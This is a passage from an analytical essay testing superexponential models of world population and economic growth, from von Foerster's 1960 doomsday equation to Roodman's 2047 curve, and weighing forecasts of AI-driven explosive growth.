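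The slowdown would have been visible earlier in growth rates than in population totals. By about 1974, when population was furthest above the curve, it was already growing more slowly than the curve required. On these figures, the curve overtook the actual population about twenty years later, between 1993 and 1994. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (Willms, 2010) has population still slightly ahead in 1994, but a 1% difference in population estimates would explain this.

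After that the error grew quickly. The formula gives 179 billion people one year before the predicted date. The actual population on the predicted date was about 8.3 billion, according to HeadTopics' *Doomsday-Prognose 2026*. That is slightly more than the peak Yakovenko predicts for 2030, though the World Bank figures he uses are a little lower.

Moving the singularity to a later date doesn't make the equation match population growth since 1960. *End of the world in 2026?*, an interactive page about the 1960 paper, suggests that a singularity around 2100 also fits reasonably well if the exponent is 1.17. But on that curve, population growth rises from 0.8% a year in 1960 to 1.4% in 2019, whereas actual growth fell by almost half between the 1960s and 2019. Every curve in this family has the same problem, because its growth rate can only rise. Willms replaced the equation with one that levels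 off, but the new equation has five adjustable constants.

Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not expect the population to become infinite. His paper was partly an argument for birth control. But he and his colleagues wrote that they could predict the doomsday date to within about ten years, and they expected technology to keep feeding the growing population for at least three more generations. They were roughly right about technology, since average income per person rose 3.5-fold between 1960 and 2019 in Roodman's series.

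### The demographic transition

The curve was first too low and then too high, and the demographic transition can explain both errors. Death rates fell before birth rates, so population grew unusually fast for some decades. Von Foerster and colleagues noticed in 1960 that people were living longer and that the gap between births and deaths was widening, and so expected growth to keep accelerating. Annual growth stayed at 2.0% to 2.1% from 1962 to 1973, then declined as families became smaller. Average births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to United Nations figures that Roodman cites.

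Von Foerster and colleagues based their equation on the assumption that a population's growth rate reflects, in a sense, its living standard. That was reasonable while extra food kept more children alive, but it has not held since the 1960s, as incomes have risen enormously and population growth has slowed.

In the Los Angeles Times' *25 Years After ‘Limits to Growth,’ the Earth Betters the Experts*, the demographer Joel Cohen attributed smaller families mainly to women's education and work. For every 100 men in the workforce worldwide, there were 37 women in 1970 and 62 in 1990. Roodman's model relies on a related explanation from Galor, that parents choose to have fewer children and give them more education. In both accounts, economic development itself weakens the link from output to population.

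Policy contributed too. Von Foerster and colleagues wanted to cut the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family, and mentioned heavy taxes on larger families as one proposal. IBTimes UK notes that the birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. China limited most couples to one child for decades, and in Bangladesh 36,000 women were distributing contraceptives in the countryside by the 1990s. But births also fell in many countries that never restricted family size.

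### Alexander's argument about 1960

The blogger Scott Alexander extends this explanation from population to the economy. He plots how long world output took to double at each date against the years remaining until 2020. The doubling times shrink along a roughly straight line until about 1960 and then stop shrinking. Alexander concludes that the fall in births cancelled the economic singularity.

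Extra output used to lead to more inventors, but now it mostly goes to machines and higher living standards. A tractor can replace many farm workers but can't invent anything, so the economy grows without the number of potential inventors growing at an increasing rate. Alexander adds that machines able to do research could restore the link between extra output and more invention.

He finds some support in British history. Britain's economy roughly follows a hyperbola only from about 1650 to 1850, when extra output led to population growth. Plagues had held the population down before then, and smaller families slowed its growth afterwards. Britain left its curve before the world did, as we would expect if both left for the same reason. But this is one country over two centuries, and the fit is loose.

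One reader objected that using 2020 as the end date creates much of the apparent break. With 2050 or 2100 instead, the recent points bunch together and a straight line passes close to most of them. Alexander replied with a chart by Christiano that uses the size of the economy instead of the date and shows the same pattern. Growth rates from Roodman's series, which don't depend on the end date, support that reply. World output grew 5.0% a year in the 1960s and 3.6% a year from 2010 to 2019, when the economy was several times larger.

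The timing is a more serious difficulty, because world growth slowed in the 1970s, but a smaller generation born in that decade couldn't have reduced the number of researchers until the 1990s. Fewer births must at first have slowed growth more directly, since output growth is roughly the sum of population growth and growth in income per person. Between the 1960s and the 2010s, population growth fell by about 0.8 percentage points and growth in income per person by about 0.6. Slower population growth therefore accounts directly for a little over half of the slowdown.

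It doesn't explain why income growth failed to speed up. Alexander suggests that most inventions come from a few rich countries, where population growth slowed earlier, and that a rising share of people doing research partly offset that slowdown. This brings his argument close to Jones's theory. It also makes 1960 a less natural turning point, since that share kept rising for decades afterwards.

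### Steady growth at the frontier

Output per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, according to Roodman. The country has been at or near the frontier for most of that time, so little of this growth came from copying richer economies. World income per person has followed a different course, as Roodman's figures imply:

| Period | Growth of world income per person, per year |
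|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | 0.4% |
| 1870–1913 | 1.3% |
| 1913–1950 | 0.8% |
| 1950–1973 | 2.9% |
| 1973–2019 | 1.9% |

World income growth rose from far below the American rate to well above it, then fell back to about the American rate. This pattern would occur if industrial methods spread from a few countries to most of the world while growth in the leading countries stayed steady. Countries that are catching up can grow faster than the leaders for a while, as Japan did, but then they slow down. Much of the acceleration in world income since 1820 may therefore have come from more countries adopting industrial methods, which can happen only once.

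Growth in total world output hasn't accelerated since the 1960s either. It averaged 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019, according to International Monetary Fund (IMF) figures reported in NCB Capital Markets' *IMF Cuts the Outlook for Global Growth* (2026). Khaleej Times reports growth of 3.5% in 2025 and gives the IMF's latest forecasts as 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. War and high oil prices have lowered the 2026 forecast, while investment in AI has raised it. In Associated Press' *IMF Raises its Forecast for World Growth this Year* (2026), the IMF says that the world economy "is not simply slowing or accelerating" but that growth is shifting between countries.

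### Roodman's 2047 curve since 2019

Some of the models reach infinite output at dates that have passed. Korotayev and Malkov's preferred output curve becomes infinite in 2005, but they published it in 2012, so it was not a forecast. Roodman's median date of 2047 is still ahead, and his data end in 2019, so the seven years since then can be used to test his model.

The following comparison is a new calculation from Roodman's estimates and not one of his published results. With B = 0.552 and 28 years left in 2019, the rule for the time remaining gives

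growth rate in 2019 = 1/(0.552 × 28) = 6.5% a year

By 2026 there are 21 years left, so output on the curve should have multiplied by

(28/21)^(1/0.552) = 1.7

and should now be growing by 8.6% a year. If the world economy had instead grown by 3.5% in each of the seven years, output would have multiplied by

1.035^7 = 1.27

This probably overstates output, because it leaves out the 2020 recession. Output is therefore at least a quarter below the curve, and it is growing at little more than a third of the curve's rate.

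But Roodman's full model gives a wide range around that curve. With his estimates held fixed, the 90% range for output in 2026 is about 1 to 3 times its 2019 level. Growth of 3.5% a year falls near the 19th percentile, so seven years of slow growth would not be unusual under the model. The range is this wide because the model's shocks are too large. Since it runs from stagnation to a tripling of output, the model is very hard to refute with seven years of data.

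The model's prediction becomes easier to test as the date approaches. If output keeps growing by about 3.3% a year, it will fall below the model's 5th percentile in about 2037. Restarting the model from newer figures would avoid that result, because each restart discards the earlier error. Restarting it from 2026, with the other estimates unchanged, moves the median date from 2047 to about 2051. Refitting the model to new data can delay the date further, as it did when Roodman added the figures for 2010 and 2019.

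### A permanent end, a pause or a mistaken rule

One reading of the record is that the old pattern was real but ended when higher output stopped leading to faster population growth. World output growth should then settle at the frontier's growth in income per person, 1.7% a year, plus population growth. According to HeadTopics, the United Nations projects that population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, which implies average growth of less than 0.4% a year until then. Together, these rates give about 2% a year, plus a temporary boost from countries that are still catching up. In Jones's theory, even the 1.7% would eventually decline once the number of researchers stopped growing.

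The slowdown could instead be the century-long pause that Roodman considers possible. In his series, world output stayed at about $88 billion from 200 to 500 CE and fell between 1300 and 1400, yet growth later became faster than ever. If acceleration resumed now from 3.1% a year, with B at 0.55, growth would reach about 4.5% by 2045. To return to the 2047 curve, growth would have to jump to over 7% a year at the economy's present size.

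Earlier pauses in growth are weaker precedents for the present one than they look. World output rose by only about half between 1 and 1000 CE, so the equation predicts little acceleration over that period. Between 1960 and 2019 output rose almost ninefold, which should have more than tripled the growth rate, but growth slowed. Measured against the predicted acceleration, the present pause is far larger than the medieval one. It also has a different cause. Higher incomes helped the population recover after the Black Death, but they now go with smaller families, so prosperity alone won't restart population growth.

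The remaining possibility is that no single rule ever linked growth to size, and growth rose in a few separate steps. The spread of industrial growth to more countries fits this view well. For the next few decades, it predicts roughly what a permanent end to the acceleration would, which is growth of 2% or 3% a year unless something new changes the economy. If the loop was real, restoring its missing link should make growth speed up again, but without a general rule, the economy's size gives no reason to expect that. A forecast of another acceleration would then have to rest on evidence about the new technology or institution itself.

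Growth since 1960 is strong evidence against the claim that the old equation still holds, and some evidence against a temporary pause. It can't show whether the equation was right before 1960, because we would see the same slow growth since then whether the equation stopped working or never worked.

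## What the fit implies for future growth and for AI

The superexponential equation has described growth poorly since 1960, but people still use it to draw conclusions about the future. Some extrapolate the curve to predict when explosive growth will occur. Others argue from the long record that growth could change far more than recent decades suggest. A third group takes the fit as evidence for a feedback loop in which more people produce more ideas and those ideas support more people. They expect the loop to resume if AI can do people's work. These conclusions rest on different premises, so an objection to one may not apply to the others.

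| Conclusion | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| World output will be growing by 30% a year by about 2043 | The equation has the right form and constants, and it still holds |
| Growth far above 3% a year is a serious possibility | Past changes in the growth rate are a fair guide to how much it could change again |
| Machines that replace workers would make growth accelerate | The loop caused the past acceleration, falling birth rates broke it, and AI can restore it |

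### Reading a date off the curve

Forecasters usually call growth explosive when world output rises by 30% a year or more. At that rate, output would multiply about 700-fold in 25 years, more than it did between 1000 CE and 2019. In Roodman's model, the median year in which growth first reaches 30% is 2043.

That date is early partly because the curve already implies growth about twice as fast as the real economy's, so on paper much of the climb to 30% has already happened. The rule for the time remaining shows what difference this makes. With B = 0.552 and growth of 3.1% in 2026, the time until growth reaches 30% is

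1/(0.552 × 0.031) − 1/(0.552 × 0.30) = 58 − 6 = 52 years

which gives a date of about 2078. Starting from 2% growth gives about 2110. Both dates assume that acceleration resumes immediately and at its old strength.

The equation is also one of many that produce faster-than-exponential growth. Ord compares them by how much a quantity y increases per unit of time.

| Increase per unit of time | Pattern of growth | Infinite at a finite date? |
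|---|---|---|
| y | Exponential | No |
| y log y | Double exponential | No |
| y log y × log(log y) | Triple exponential | No |
| y (log y)² | Superexponential | Yes |
| y^1.1 | Superexponential, with B = 0.1 | Yes |

The explosive equations differ from the others in how they behave at sizes far beyond any that people have observed. Ord therefore concludes that returns over a finite period can't show whether a process will explode. For example, a quantity whose monthly growth rate rises from 10% to 20% to 30%, and keeps rising by ten points a month, is still finite at every future date, though its early growth may look explosive.

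Adding chance to the model doesn't remove this dependence on the equation. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) analyses a process that grows in random jumps, each of which multiplies its size by the same factor. If jumps arrive at a rate ν(x) when the size is x, and this rate never falls as size increases, the process becomes infinite with probability 1 when

∫ dx/(x ν(x)), from the starting size to infinity

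is finite, and with probability 0 otherwise. Randomness changes the date of the explosion but not whether it happens. If the rate of jumps levels off, there is no explosion.

If B is above zero, growth accelerated, but predicting a date also requires the value of B, the form of the equation and the correct current growth rate.

### The case for an outside view

Roodman wanted to test the usual forecast that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, and he did not present 2047 as a literal prediction. He calls that forecast an inside view because it relies on details of the present case, such as slowing population growth. Even in the United Nations' high projection, population growth falls from 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100.

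The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in 1979 that people forecast more accurately when they consult the record of similar cases (the outside view) as well as the details of the case at hand (the inside view). For Roodman, the relevant record is how the world economy's growth rate has changed in the past. Hardly anyone foresaw the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and a forecaster who had studied only the details of the preceding century would probably have missed both. Roodman claims only that comparing the two views may reveal something, not that the outside view should override the inside view.

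According to Davidson, growth in world output first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Another tenfold increase would take it to 30%. The chance of another increase depends on whether we measure the intervals between increases in years or in doublings of output. Two increases in about 6,900 years suggest a chance of roughly 3% per century. But in Roodman's series, output doubled between six and seven times from 5000 BCE to the first increase, and about four times from the first to the second. It has doubled nearly five times since 1913, so by this measure another increase is about due. Counting in doublings assumes that the size of the economy drives its growth, which is the point in dispute.

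Garfinkel doubts that one variable can support such a forecast, because he thinks farming and industrial economies worked too differently. There is only one world economy, so forecasters can't compare it with others the way a planner compares finished railways to estimate the cost of a new one. If size was the main cause of the economy's growth, its history still provides many comparable observations. Otherwise, the record shows that growth can change enormously, but we can't use it to estimate reliably how likely another such change is.

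Giving the model even a little weight can change a forecast greatly. In the most comprehensive survey Davidson could find, economists' average forecast of growth in world income per person up to 2100 was 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Their answers fitted a normal distribution, under which the chance of average growth above 10% would be less than one in a trillion. Giving Roodman's model a weight of 1% raises that chance to nearly 1%. The survey is weak evidence about such extremes, because its organisers showed the experts growth rates only for 1900 to 2000 and didn't ask about explosive growth, and the experts rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10.

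The weight given to the model should change with the evidence, though. With Roodman's estimates held fixed, his model gives about an 11% chance that output would multiply by between 1.2 and 1.35 from 2019 to 2026. An ordinary forecast made in 2019 might have given that range a 70% chance. Output probably did end up in that range, so on these figures someone who began with 10% confidence in the model should now have less than 2%. This is evidence against the claim that the equation still holds, but it has much less bearing on what would happen if AI changed the economy.

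Expected values are a poor way to use such a small weight. Roodman's model makes infinite output by 2100 almost certain, so any positive weight on it, whether 1% or one in a billion, makes expected output in 2100 infinite. That average can't guide a decision because it ignores the strength of the evidence. Capping output doesn't help much, because the result then depends almost entirely on the cap, and the historical series contains no information about where to set it. With a 1% weight and a cap of a thousand times present output, the model adds about ten times present output to the average. Raising the cap to a million times present output increases that contribution to ten thousand times present output. It is better to estimate the probability of something that could happen, such as 30% growth by a given year.

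### What the infinity could mean

Johansen and Sornette interpret a singularity as a sign of an approaching change of regime, like water freezing or boiling. This explains why a model can describe the past well and still fail later, but it doesn't identify the new regime. Growth could level off, settle at a new steady rate or turn into collapse.

Roodman suggests the change could come from things his model leaves out, such as the time people take to adopt inventions. He suggests that ignoring this delay may be accurate enough when growth is 1% a year, but perhaps not at 1% an hour. His curve reaches that rate about a week before it goes to infinity. But delays could matter much sooner. At 30% a year, output doubles every 2.6 years, less time than many factories and power stations take to plan and build.

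Ord describes how such delays change the path of growth, using an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the example, AI systems design faster computers and also run on them. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, speed eventually rises about 4,000-fold a year but never becomes infinite. Ord thinks AI research could plausibly follow a similar sequence, in which growth accelerates while the feedback loop gets shorter, then continues at a fast exponential rate, and finally levels off.

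Limited energy also sets a ceiling on output, as Roodman accepts, but growth could still be explosive before output reaches it. If the ceiling were a thousand times present output, growth of 30% a year could continue for 26 years before reaching it.

Roodman simulates a growing economy that uses up its natural resources and collapses. He concludes that the infinities in simpler models indicate instability, and that the economy could rise or fall dramatically. This conclusion goes beyond the historical data, which contain long lulls and declines but no global collapse of that kind. But growth in the simulation accelerates without reaching infinity, so the infinity in simpler models is no reason to reject every model of accelerating growth.

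### Restoring the link with AI

Roodman's forecast of 30% growth by 2043 conflicts with the steady growth of frontier economies. Davidson concluded that the forecast isn't reliable by default, because higher output stopped leading to larger populations in developed countries around 1880. He argued instead that growth could become explosive if AI can replace human workers across most of the economy.

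His example is a company that invents robots able to do any job more cheaply than a person. Total labour is then human labour plus robot labour, and people can use extra output to build more robots. The old feedback loop between people and ideas could then resume, with robots in place of people.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, give a condition that shows why replacing labour matters so much. Let a be the percentage by which output rises when every input that investment can expand, apart from technology, rises by 1%. Growth accelerates if

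a + λ/β > 1

where λ and β are the constants in Jones's equation for ideas. If output rises by 1%, investment in these inputs adds a% to output, and investment in research adds another λ/β%. Growth speeds up if the two together come to more than 1%. The estimates by Bloom and colleagues imply that λ/β is about 0.32.

In the simple version of Solow's model, investment can expand capital but not labour, so a is 0.3, the sum is 0.62, and growth doesn't accelerate. If AI could do everything that workers do, a would be close to 1 and the sum about 1.3. Growth would accelerate once a exceeded 0.68, which AI would reach by taking over a little more than half of labour's contribution. This threshold is optimistic, because the formula assumes that plentiful AI labour can make up for scarce human labour.

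Historical evidence is only secondary support for this argument. Erdil and Besiroglu note that the theory fits both the acceleration before the demographic transition and the lack of acceleration since, though they acknowledge reasonable debate about the ancient data. They say they would still find the basic argument persuasive if the theory explained economic history poorly. Holden Karnofsky, who writes Cold Takes and also argues that AI could transform growth, calls the historical data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration.

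Roodman sees testing an equation and testing a theory as intertwined, though he adds that a theory implies an equation more readily than the reverse. This limits what the fit can show about AI, because several theories lead to similar curves and only some of them imply that adding AI workers would restart the acceleration. If better institutions caused most of the past acceleration, for example, a larger workforce might do much less to restart it.

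Another of Erdil and Besiroglu's arguments requires no acceleration in technology. They assume constant returns to scale and let investment expand both machines and AI workers. Growth then stays above 30% a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where c is the cost of the computing hardware and electricity for an AI that does one person's work, and s is the share of output that people invest. They estimate c at $15,000, based on 2023 hardware prices and a guess that the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. The required investment share is then 20%, which is within the historical range for Western countries. If matching a worker took ten times as much computation, people would have to invest all of their output. The result therefore depends on the efficiency of AI and the price of chips. Delays of a few years in building the AI workers reduce the growth rate only slightly.

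The historical loop was also slow, because people take many years to grow up. If AI restored it today at its old strength, growth would reach 30% in about 2078, by the calculation above. Forecasts of explosive growth within ten or twenty years therefore depend on people producing AI workers much faster than earlier generations could raise children. Computer manufacturing may well make that possible, but the output of past centuries provides no evidence either way.

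### Tasks that resist automation

The main economic objection is that if production requires many different tasks, the ones AI can't do may hold back everything else. Philippe Aghion and colleagues developed this objection in a model that Davidson discusses. Suppose that no task can substitute for another, and AI takes over half of them at negligible cost. The people who did those tasks move to the remaining half, so twice as many people work on each, and output doubles. If this took ten years, output would grow by about 7% a year. Automating 90% of tasks over ten years would multiply output tenfold, or 26% growth a year, and growth would then slow unless automation continued.

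These figures assume people don't become more productive at the remaining tasks, and real businesses can often reorganise work to avoid a bottleneck. Davidson accepts that some tasks may remain because customers want a person to do them, such as caring for the sick. He finds the objection partly convincing, since AI could become very widespread without causing explosive growth.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the same reasoning to AI research itself. The question is whether AI could keep speeding up its own development with a fixed number of human researchers and computer chips. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output can't exceed

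L (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. With the value of σ that Tadepalli uses, 0.61, automating half the tasks raises research output at most about sixfold, and automating 90% raises it at most about 370-fold.

For AI progress to keep accelerating, AI must therefore become able to do more of the tasks and produce more research from the same chips. Each requires a return above 1, meaning that doubling total research effort more than doubles what it achieves. Tadepalli estimates the return at 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, but the 95% ranges are 0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52, so either condition could fail. Both hold in 49% of simulations. Progress never keeps accelerating in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains,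 but it does in 85% of the fifth with the fastest gains.

These estimates come from recent AI systems, not from ancient population figures. They also concern the speed of AI progress rather than the growth of world output. A self-improving AI might transform software while construction, medicine and farming changed more slowly. The model also leaves out the chips needed to train new systems and run experiments, and a shortage of them could stop the acceleration even if both conditions hold.

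Tadepalli bases the estimate for the range of tasks on a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. The measure is how long a task would take a human if an AI completes it in half of its attempts. Ord warns that even an infinite value on such a measure would show only that AI is perfectly reliable on tasks of that kind. It wouldn't show that AI could replace every worker, the way Davidson's robots do.

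Davidson lists other possible limits, including regulation, the supply of materials, slow physical experiments and the time people need to adjust. He thinks there is a less than 50% chance that such a bottleneck would prevent growth of 30% a year, partly because that is only about three times as fast as China's economy grew from 1979 to 2018 (9.5% a year). But China was catching up with richer countries, and 30% is fifteen times the roughly 2% annual growth in income per person in frontier economies. The limits may also apply to only part of the economy. Davidson mentions the economist Anton Korinek's suggestion that an economy of AI systems might grow by 30% a year while the human economy it trades with does not.

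### Signs of acceleration so far

If explosive growth were close, some signs should already be visible in economic data. For example, as machines replaced workers, a growing share of income would go to the owners of machines. In a 2021 study, William Nordhaus looked for evidence of an approaching acceleration and found none. Davidson took this as a reason to doubt that growth would become explosive within about twenty years, but thought it was weak evidence about later decades. Nordhaus's tests predate the latest AI systems, so they don't measure those systems' effects on the economy.

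Tadepalli reports that the length of task AI can complete on METR's measure has doubled every four to seven months, and that AI companies say their systems already speed up the companies' own research. World output shows no comparable acceleration, even with the boost from investment in AI. That boost isn't evidence that the loop has restarted, because building data centres raises output even if AI hasn't yet made other work more productive.

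Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth vary widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add a total of 0.93% to 1.56% to output over ten years, with the higher figures requiring a large investment boom. Leopold Aschenbrenner, author of the essay *Situational Awareness*, thinks growth could reach 30% a year or more. Not everyone who expects extremely powerful AI predicts explosive growth. Eliezer Yudkowsky has said he mainly expects growth to stay at 5% a year until AI kills everyone.

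| Forecast | Growth | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman's model | 30% a year by 2043 (median) | World output since 10,000 BCE |
| Davidson | More than a 10% chance of 30% a year by 2100 | Forecasts of AI, growth theory and history |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | About even odds of explosive growth by 2100 | Growth theory and the cost of AI workers |
| Aschenbrenner | Possibly 30% a year or more | Rapid progress in AI |
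| Acemoglu | 0.93% to 1.56% in total over ten years | A modest effect of AI on production |

Only Roodman's figure comes directly from the historical curve. Davidson multiplies the probability that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time (more than 30%) by the probability that it then causes explosive growth (more than one-third). The 30% estimate dates from 2021, and progress since then is a reason to raise it. Raising it to 80% and keeping the other estimate at one-third would give about 27%. Someone who rejected the historical evidence would lower only the probability that advanced AI causes explosive growth, and perhaps not by much, because Erdil and Besiroglu's models predict explosive growth without relying on that evidence. Doubt that AI could take over most tasks would be a reason to lower both probabilities, however well the curve fits the past.
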